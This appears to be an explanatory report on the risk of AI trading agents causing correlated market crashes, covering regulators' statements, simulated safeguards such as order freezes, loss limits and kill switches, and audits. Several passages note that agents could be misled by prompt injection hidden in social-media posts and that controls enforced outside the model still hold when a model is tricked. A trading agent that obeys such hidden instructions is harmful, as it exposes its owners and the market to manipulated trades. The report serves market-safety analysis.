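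Breeden's main evidence about current use was an industry review, which suggested that trading firms mostly gave autonomous AI lower-risk tasks such as research. This eases concern about agents placing bad orders more than concern about correlated responses, because fund managers who read research from the same model can make the same mistake even if they place every order themselves.

The Bank and the FCA published newer figures in October 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), these were the shares of firms answering the full survey that used each kind of agent:

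| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a firm can use several kinds. They show that many financial firms already let agents act, but the figures aren't limited to trading.

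In November the FPC still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, Business Quarter reported, but it wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority. It was concerned that agents responding to similar information could move deposits and investments faster, leaving banks and regulators less time to react. This could happen, it noted, even if every agent did what its designers intended. Portfolio insurance in 1987 also sped up selling while working as intended.

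The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which sets out the views of its Financial Policy Committee, said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and when they interact. It linked this difficulty mainly to cyber and operational risks, and to firms' growing dependence on common technologies.

The report has better evidence of a similar danger that can arise without AI. Hedge funds with a lot of borrowed money follow similar strategies in many countries' government bond markets. The Bank's market contacts suggested that some of these funds had contributed to a rise in French government borrowing costs by cutting their positions. Spillovers to other markets were limited. Agents would add to a problem that regulators already find difficult and that involves far more money than Robinhood's agentic accounts hold.

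None of these Bank of England statements includes a probability of an agent-driven crash. That seems right to me, because the probability would depend mostly on how much money people entrust to agents in the next few years, and adoption can change quickly, as it has at Robinhood. Regulators may act too late if they wait for clear evidence of harm, but acting on the simulations alone could restrict agents that make prices more accurate.

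Better data would narrow the disagreement. In October 2025 the FSB reported that most authorities were still in the early stages of monitoring AI and lacked the data to do it well. It has since drawn up 12 practices for firms that adopt AI, including testing and oversight by managers. These should help each firm control its own agents, but a firm that follows them may still not know when its competitors' agents are about to make the same trade.

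### Do they mean social media?

Authorities usually write about shared models, data and "triggers", and seldom about social media. Breeden's speech doesn't mention it. The FPC's concern about agents responding to similar information would cover a viral post, but also an interest rate decision or a company's results. The FSB came closer to addressing social media in 2024, when it warned that generative AI could help people create and spread disinformation in financial markets.

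Regulators have paid more attention to social media in bank runs. On 9 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, concluded that social media, closely connected customers and easy online withdrawals may have changed how fast a run can happen. People made those decisions, and they had good reason to leave, since the bank had large losses and insurance didn't cover most of the deposits. An agent that monitors the news and can move its owner's savings would remove the remaining delay. For most households, however, a well-designed agent should leave the money where it is, because deposit insurance protects it.

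Members of the US Congress asked the clearest official question about agents and social media. On 23 June 2026, less than a month after Robinhood opened its platform to outside agents, seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins. They asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk that agents would act on social media rumours, false information invented by a model, or instructions hidden in text the agents read, known as prompt injection (Foster and Sherman, 2026).

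According to the letter, another risk was that agents might make correlated trades because they had learned from similar data, responded to market signals in similar ways or been programmed to prefer certain financial products. Central banks have given the last possibility less attention. If a company that supplies agents had a reason to favour one fund, it could steer thousands of customers into that fund at once, even if none of the agents misread any information.

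The letter acknowledged that AI could help investors make faster and better-informed decisions. Its concerns about individual customers were based partly on brokers' own warnings that agents may misinterpret instructions or use outdated information. It also argued that agents could endanger the whole market, but gave no example of agents that had traded together.

Foster and Sherman also asked the SEC to revisit the issues behind a rule it proposed in 2023, when Gensler was chair. The proposed rule dealt with conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025. *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) described the letter as a request for clarity about who is legally responsible for agents' trades.

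The members asked for written answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), found no public reply by 13 August. The SEC could have replied privately. It also had no obligation to treat the matter as urgently as the members did, since their party was in the minority and couldn't compel an answer.

In *AI and Central Banking* (2025), Barr of the Federal Reserve described its long-standing interest in using AI for its own work. At the same event, he said he worried that the United States would lower its guardrails too far, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI* (2025). He and the Bank of England see much the same danger, but Breeden was asking whether existing rules go far enough, while Barr was worried about losing some of them.

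## Which safeguards would prevent a crash?

In simulations, the most effective safeguards automatically pause or slow agents' trades, regardless of the model's analysis of the news. Using a wider mix of models is much less effective. Exchanges and brokers already have automatic controls, but hundreds of small, valid orders can get past all of them.

### The rules already in force

Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all US shares for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 percent below the previous day's close, unless the fall comes late in the day. A 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. These rules do nothing about a crash in a single stock. Even on 5 November 2026, the S&P 500 closed 4.4 percent lower, well short of the 7 percent threshold.

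A rule called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) lets an individual stock trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, according to the LULD Operating Committee, which runs the rule for the exchanges. For stocks above $3, the band extends 5 percent above and below that average for companies in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, and 10 percent for most others. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for at least five minutes.

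If Tarn's stock has averaged $50, its band runs from $45 to $55, or from $47.50 to $52.50 if Tarn is a large company. In the first Tarn example, 100 agents sold at once and pushed the price down to $49. With the same buyers, 500 agents would have to sell at once to push it to $45. The bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., so they don't protect an agent that reacts to a hoax in the evening.

A slightly slower fall can avoid a pause because the average falls along with the price. Suppose Tarn is a large company and its price falls steadily from $50 to $46 over four minutes. The last five minutes include one minute at $50 and four minutes averaging $48, so the average is $48.40 and the bottom of the band is $45.98. At $46, the price has fallen 8 percent but is still inside the band.

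Under the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, a broker with direct access to an exchange must reject orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes, for example because of their size. The broker's chief executive must certify these controls every year. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) confirms that the rule covers all orders, including automated ones. It therefore applies to a retail agent's orders, although the agent's owner has no duties under it.

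But an order to sell 34 Tarn shares from a $1,700 account is normal, and the rule doesn't require the broker to check whether thousands of other customers' agents are reacting to the same post. If a retail broker reaches the exchange only through another firm, the duty falls on that firm, which may set one credit limit for the whole broker.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their waiting orders. RTS 6 doesn't bind a customer who runs an agent at home, because they aren't an investment firm, but it might bind a broker that runs agents for its customers. Cancelling waiting orders also has little effect on an agent whose orders trade within a second of arriving.

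FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, also oversees US brokers. Its *GenAI* states that FINRA's existing rules, including the duty to supervise, apply when brokers use generative AI. It is less clear how far that duty extends to an outside agent that a customer connects. According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, FINRA increasingly expects clear limits on agents' authority and good logs, but has not formally changed its rules.

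### Stopping agents before they sell

Wang and Saxena tested several safeguards in their simulated market for one stock. With 400 agents running on DeepSeek, these were the average deepest falls:

| Safeguard | False headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Sale of 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
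| Loss limit that halts the agent | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause copied Limit Up-Limit Down, with a 5 percent band around the recent average price. It never started in the 300 false-headline runs across the three models, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the average fell with the price. The real band moves only when the average has changed by at least 1 percent, so it lags further behind the price and might trigger a pause in some of these falls. But the simulated stock is thinly traded, and many such stocks have a 10 percent band, which is harder to reach.

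The order freeze stops all new orders from agents for ten minutes after the price falls by three times its normal variation within one minute. With the simulation's settings, that is a fall of about 0.2 percent. One agent's sale lowers the price by 0.12 percent, so a few sales are enough to stop the rest. The freeze doesn't wait for an LLM, which can take four minutes to decide in a system like TradingAgents.

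Such a sensitive trigger also causes false halts. In an hour without any shock, it halted trading an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. Each halt lasts ten minutes, so the Gemini agents would have been unable to trade for an average of 24 minutes. A trigger of five times the normal variation reduced the averages to 0.2 and 1.5 halts, and still gave good protection when combined with loss limits. Real prices jump more often than the simulation's random noise does, so false halts would probably be more common in practice.

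The freeze could also make prices less accurate. When Wang and Saxena simulated true news that lowered the stock's value by 8 percent, the freeze and loss limits kept the agents from pushing the price too low, and the price ended within 0.1 percent of the new value. But the simulation's value traders already knew the new value. In a real market, agents may be among the first to understand the news, and freezing them could leave the price wrong for longer.

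Requiring a second source before an agent acts on a headline worked almost perfectly against the false report, but did nothing when agents were reacting to prices. The check also has to work for nearly all agents. When it failed for 200 of the 400, the market still crashed in 88 percent of runs.

Checking who published a story is not enough either. The hoaxes that Wang and Saxena replayed came from sources that looked genuine, so they would probably have passed such a check. Even a second source can be wrong, as when CNBC and Reuters both carried the false report of a tariff pause. Each extra check also delays the response to true news.

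Loss limits can help or do great harm, depending on what happens when an agent reaches one. Stopping agents from trading after a 3 percent loss kept them from making the large sale worse. This limit was less reliable against the false headline because many agents sold before they had lost anything.

When the agent instead sold its shares at the same 3 percent loss, as a stop-loss order does, prices fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. The first sales pushed other agents past their loss limits, and their sales did the same to still more agents. The order freeze didn't help, because stop-loss orders bypass it.

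The collapse is that large partly because of how the simulation works. The 400 agents own 120,000 shares, and if they all sell within seconds, the price rule lowers the price from $100 to $52 or less. A real market would probably fall less, since price impact tends to level off and investors have different purchase prices. But the same mechanism does occur in real markets, as it did with portfolio insurance in 1987. This safeguard would require investors to give up some control, since an agent that stops trading leaves its owner holding a falling stock.

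Brokers are best placed to install freezes and loss limits because they can see prices and positions, and they don't need to know which model an agent uses or what it has read. A limit outside the model also keeps working if text hidden in a post tricks the model. None of the seven code releases that Wang and Saxena examined enforced a loss or position limit outside the model, and Xia and colleagues found that research papers often mention such controls but rarely describe them in enough detail to reproduce.

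A broker may hesitate to be the first to freeze its agents, though, because its customers' agents couldn't sell while agents elsewhere did. Wang and Saxena applied the freeze to every agent, and a rule for all brokers may be necessary to do the same in practice.

### Would a wider mix of models help?

Ross and colleagues doubt that using more providers would solve the problem, because their tests linked similar behaviour to models' capability, not to a shared provider. That evidence is limited, but Wang and Saxena's results also suggest that mixing models has little effect on a false headline. These are the shares of runs that ended in a flash crash:

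| Agents | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| All DeepSeek, deciding every four minutes | 92% | 100% |
| Equal mix of three models | 92% | 100% |
| DeepSeek with five investor personas | 4% | 100% |
| DeepSeek with decision cycles of one to ten minutes | 0% | 13% |

Mixing the three models made no difference here because all three usually sold on this headline. Mixing should help more with the hacked Associated Press tweet, because GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always held its shares after reading it. But about 267 agents in an even mix of 400 would still sell, which is probably enough for a crash.

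When agents reacted to the sale of 220,000 shares, the market with a mix of models fell 12.8 percent. The markets in which all agents used the same model fell 9.2, 10.8 and 17.3 percent, an average of 12.4 percent. Which models investors use can therefore matter more than how many they use, since mixing gave roughly the average result and a market in which everyone used Luna would have fallen less.

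The five personas were a long-term saver, a momentum trader, a value investor, a cautious retiree and a day trader. The savers and value investors held after the false headline, so fewer agents sold. But the momentum traders sold when prices fell, so a mix of personas can add dangerous strategies as well as safe ones. Luna agents had never made a price fall worse, but with personas they turned the smaller sale into a crash in every run.

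Varying the timing helped most, although the market still crashed in 97 percent of runs with 600 agents. Some of the benefit may come from the slower average cycle, which was five and a half minutes.

Kohli's simulation of 20 stocks measured the tail loss, the severe market-wide fall that agents cause. Moving from today's concentration to ten equal providers changed it by only 0.2 percent, with a margin of error of 5 percent. Even completely independent opinions didn't lower it. Adding random noise to each agent's opinions made things worse. In the most extreme version, the tail loss rose 12 percent, and the extra trading cost clients the equivalent of about 2.3 percent a year.

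Kohli argues that diversity still helps with crowding in individual stocks. The evidence is better for personal advice than for more providers. When agents held strong opinions, more personal advice reduced large stock moves relative to the market by 15 percent, compared with 5 percent for ten equal providers.

The strongest argument for having agents use different models is that any one model may fail or be attacked. In the false-pessimism test described earlier, misleading a provider used by 80 percent of agents lowered the market more than five times as much as misleading one used by 10 percent. Brokers could offer several models, or regulators could limit one provider's share, but some customers would then get a weaker model. Ross and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because each firm has a reason to choose the most capable model even if everyone would be better off with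 more variety.

Real customers also differ in ways unrelated to models, such as their starting portfolios. Ross and colleagues attribute much of the shared behaviour in their simulated market to identical starting portfolios, which made agents run out of cash or shares at similar moments.

### Why spreading out trades works

Kohli found that changing when and how agents trade was far more effective than changing their opinions:

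| Measure | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Give clients different settings for their risk rules | −52% |
| Cap agents' trading at 10 percent of daily volume once it passes 20 percent | −35% |
| All three | −63% |

The combined reduction stayed between 59 and 70 percent under 14 other sets of assumptions, with no measurable cost to clients. The cap limited trading on 14.6 percent of days when used alone, but on only 0.7 percent when combined with the other two measures. In the replay of the 2020 crash, the three measures together reduced the extra fall caused by agents from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5, though that estimate is very uncertain.

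Suppose 1,000 clients each own $10,000 of shares, and their agents follow a simplified risk rule to sell half when the market's annual volatility reaches 20 percent. When it does, the agents sell $5 million of shares in one day. They would sell the same amount whether they used one model or ten, because the rule depends only on volatility.

If the thresholds are instead spread evenly between 15 and 25 percent, a rise from 19 to 20 percent triggers only a tenth of the clients, who sell $500,000, or $100,000 a day over five days. If volatility keeps rising to 25 percent, the clients still sell $5 million in total, but buyers have more time to arrive. If volatility peaks at 20 percent, half of the clients never sell.

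A wider mix of models can't prevent a crash in Kohli's simulation, because opinions there mostly move money between stocks rather than out of the market. Model diversity would matter more if every investor received model-generated advice to hold cash.

The best safeguard also depends on the rule the agents follow. For agents that responded to volatility, varying the settings across agents reduced the tail loss by 65 percent, while slowing their trading reduced it by 19 percent. For agents that cut their holdings after a 15 percent loss, slower trading reduced the tail loss by 34 percent, and varying the settings had no clear effect. Sales under this second rule are already partly spread out, because clients with more cash reach a 15 percent loss later than those with more shares.

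Brokers could make these changes cheaply by varying the default settings, and regulators could require them to. Spreading a trade over five days suits a retirement portfolio, but it would remove most of the advantage of an agent that trades on news, since prices usually finish adjusting within a day or two. Varying the minute when such agents check the news would cost their owners much less.

### Disclosure, audits and labels

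Regulators could require brokers to disclose which models their customers' agents use. Ross and colleagues mention this possibility but don't test it. A broker that supplies the models already has the information, so disclosure would cost it little. The information would be harder to collect for agents that customers connect themselves, and a vendor's update could quickly make it outdated.

Disclosing which AI models investors use would show how many of them a faulty model could affect, but probably not how far the market might fall. Kohli simulated 240 markets with different settings, tested which early measurements predicted later tail losses, and found that the concentration of providers did not.

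A correlation audit would measure how alike agents are. Researchers could give many models the same scenarios, as Ross and colleagues did with seven. This is fairly cheap but doesn't show how customers' agents trade. Kohli proposes measuring actual trades across brokers, without any broker revealing its customers' orders. Each broker scales every customer's net trade so that it averages zero and has a variance of one, then adds the trades up. If S is the total for all N customers, and ρ is the average correlation between two customers' trades, then:

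average of S² = N + N(N − 1)ρ

A supervisor can therefore work out the correlation from the total alone. Brokers could use encryption to combine their sums and add a little random noise to protect individuals. With 100,000 customers, the noise typically changed the estimated number of independent investors by 0.2 percent.

Supervisors should collect the dollar totals of agents' trades as well as the correlation between those trades. In Kohli's 240 simulated markets, the correlation explained only 1 percent of the differences in later tail losses. An index that combined the size of swings in agents' total trading with market volatility and price impact explained 56 percent. Kohli tested the index only on markets generated by the same simulation, so it may do worse with real data.

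Regulators or a shared market utility would have to organise such an audit. The main difficulty would probably be getting competing brokers to agree on definitions and take part. No authority appears to run one. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has asked the Bank and the FCA for further work on agentic AI in payments and financial markets, and the Bank plans to use simulations to test for herding.

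Labels on agents' orders would give supervisors more detail. Exchanges or regulators would have to define the label, and brokers would have to attach it. This should cost Robinhood little because agents there already trade from separate accounts. In the EU, firms are already expected to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. But labels would miss orders that people place themselves on a chatbot's advice.

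Labels on AI agents' orders would let supervisors measure the agents' trading and let exchanges pause agents without stopping everyone else. The labels don't themselves prevent a crash, and no study has tested whether they would make one less likely. They should probably stay confidential, since traders who could see agents' orders in real time might sell ahead of them.

### A kill switch for the whole market

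In June 2026, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. In September, Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, had called for a kill switch.

Regulators would have to decide who could use the switch and when, and exchanges and brokers would have to carry out the order. Stopping all trading is technically simple because exchanges already do it, but it locks out buyers who could end the fall. Stopping only agents would keep other buyers in the market, but it would require labels identifying agents and would shut out agents that buy after a fall, as Gemini's sometimes did.

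The closest real test was the futures halt of October 1987. The Dow rose during the halt, then lost most of its gain once portfolio insurers could sell again. A halt can delay selling, but the sellers may still want to sell when it ends.

Kohli's cap is a milder version of the same idea, since it slows agents without stopping them. On its own, it reduced the tail loss by 27 to 59 percent, depending on how strict it was. The strictest version limited trading on more than half of all days, which would be hard to justify for a danger that has not yet appeared in a real market. A cap or halt could also backfire if agents expect it and rush to sell before it starts.

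Breeden also raised the possibility of building public goals into agents' instructions. An agent might then avoid selling during a panic, even when selling would help its owner. Firms would have little reason to offer such an agent unless their competitors had to do the same. No experiment has yet shown that agents would follow such an instruction during a crash.
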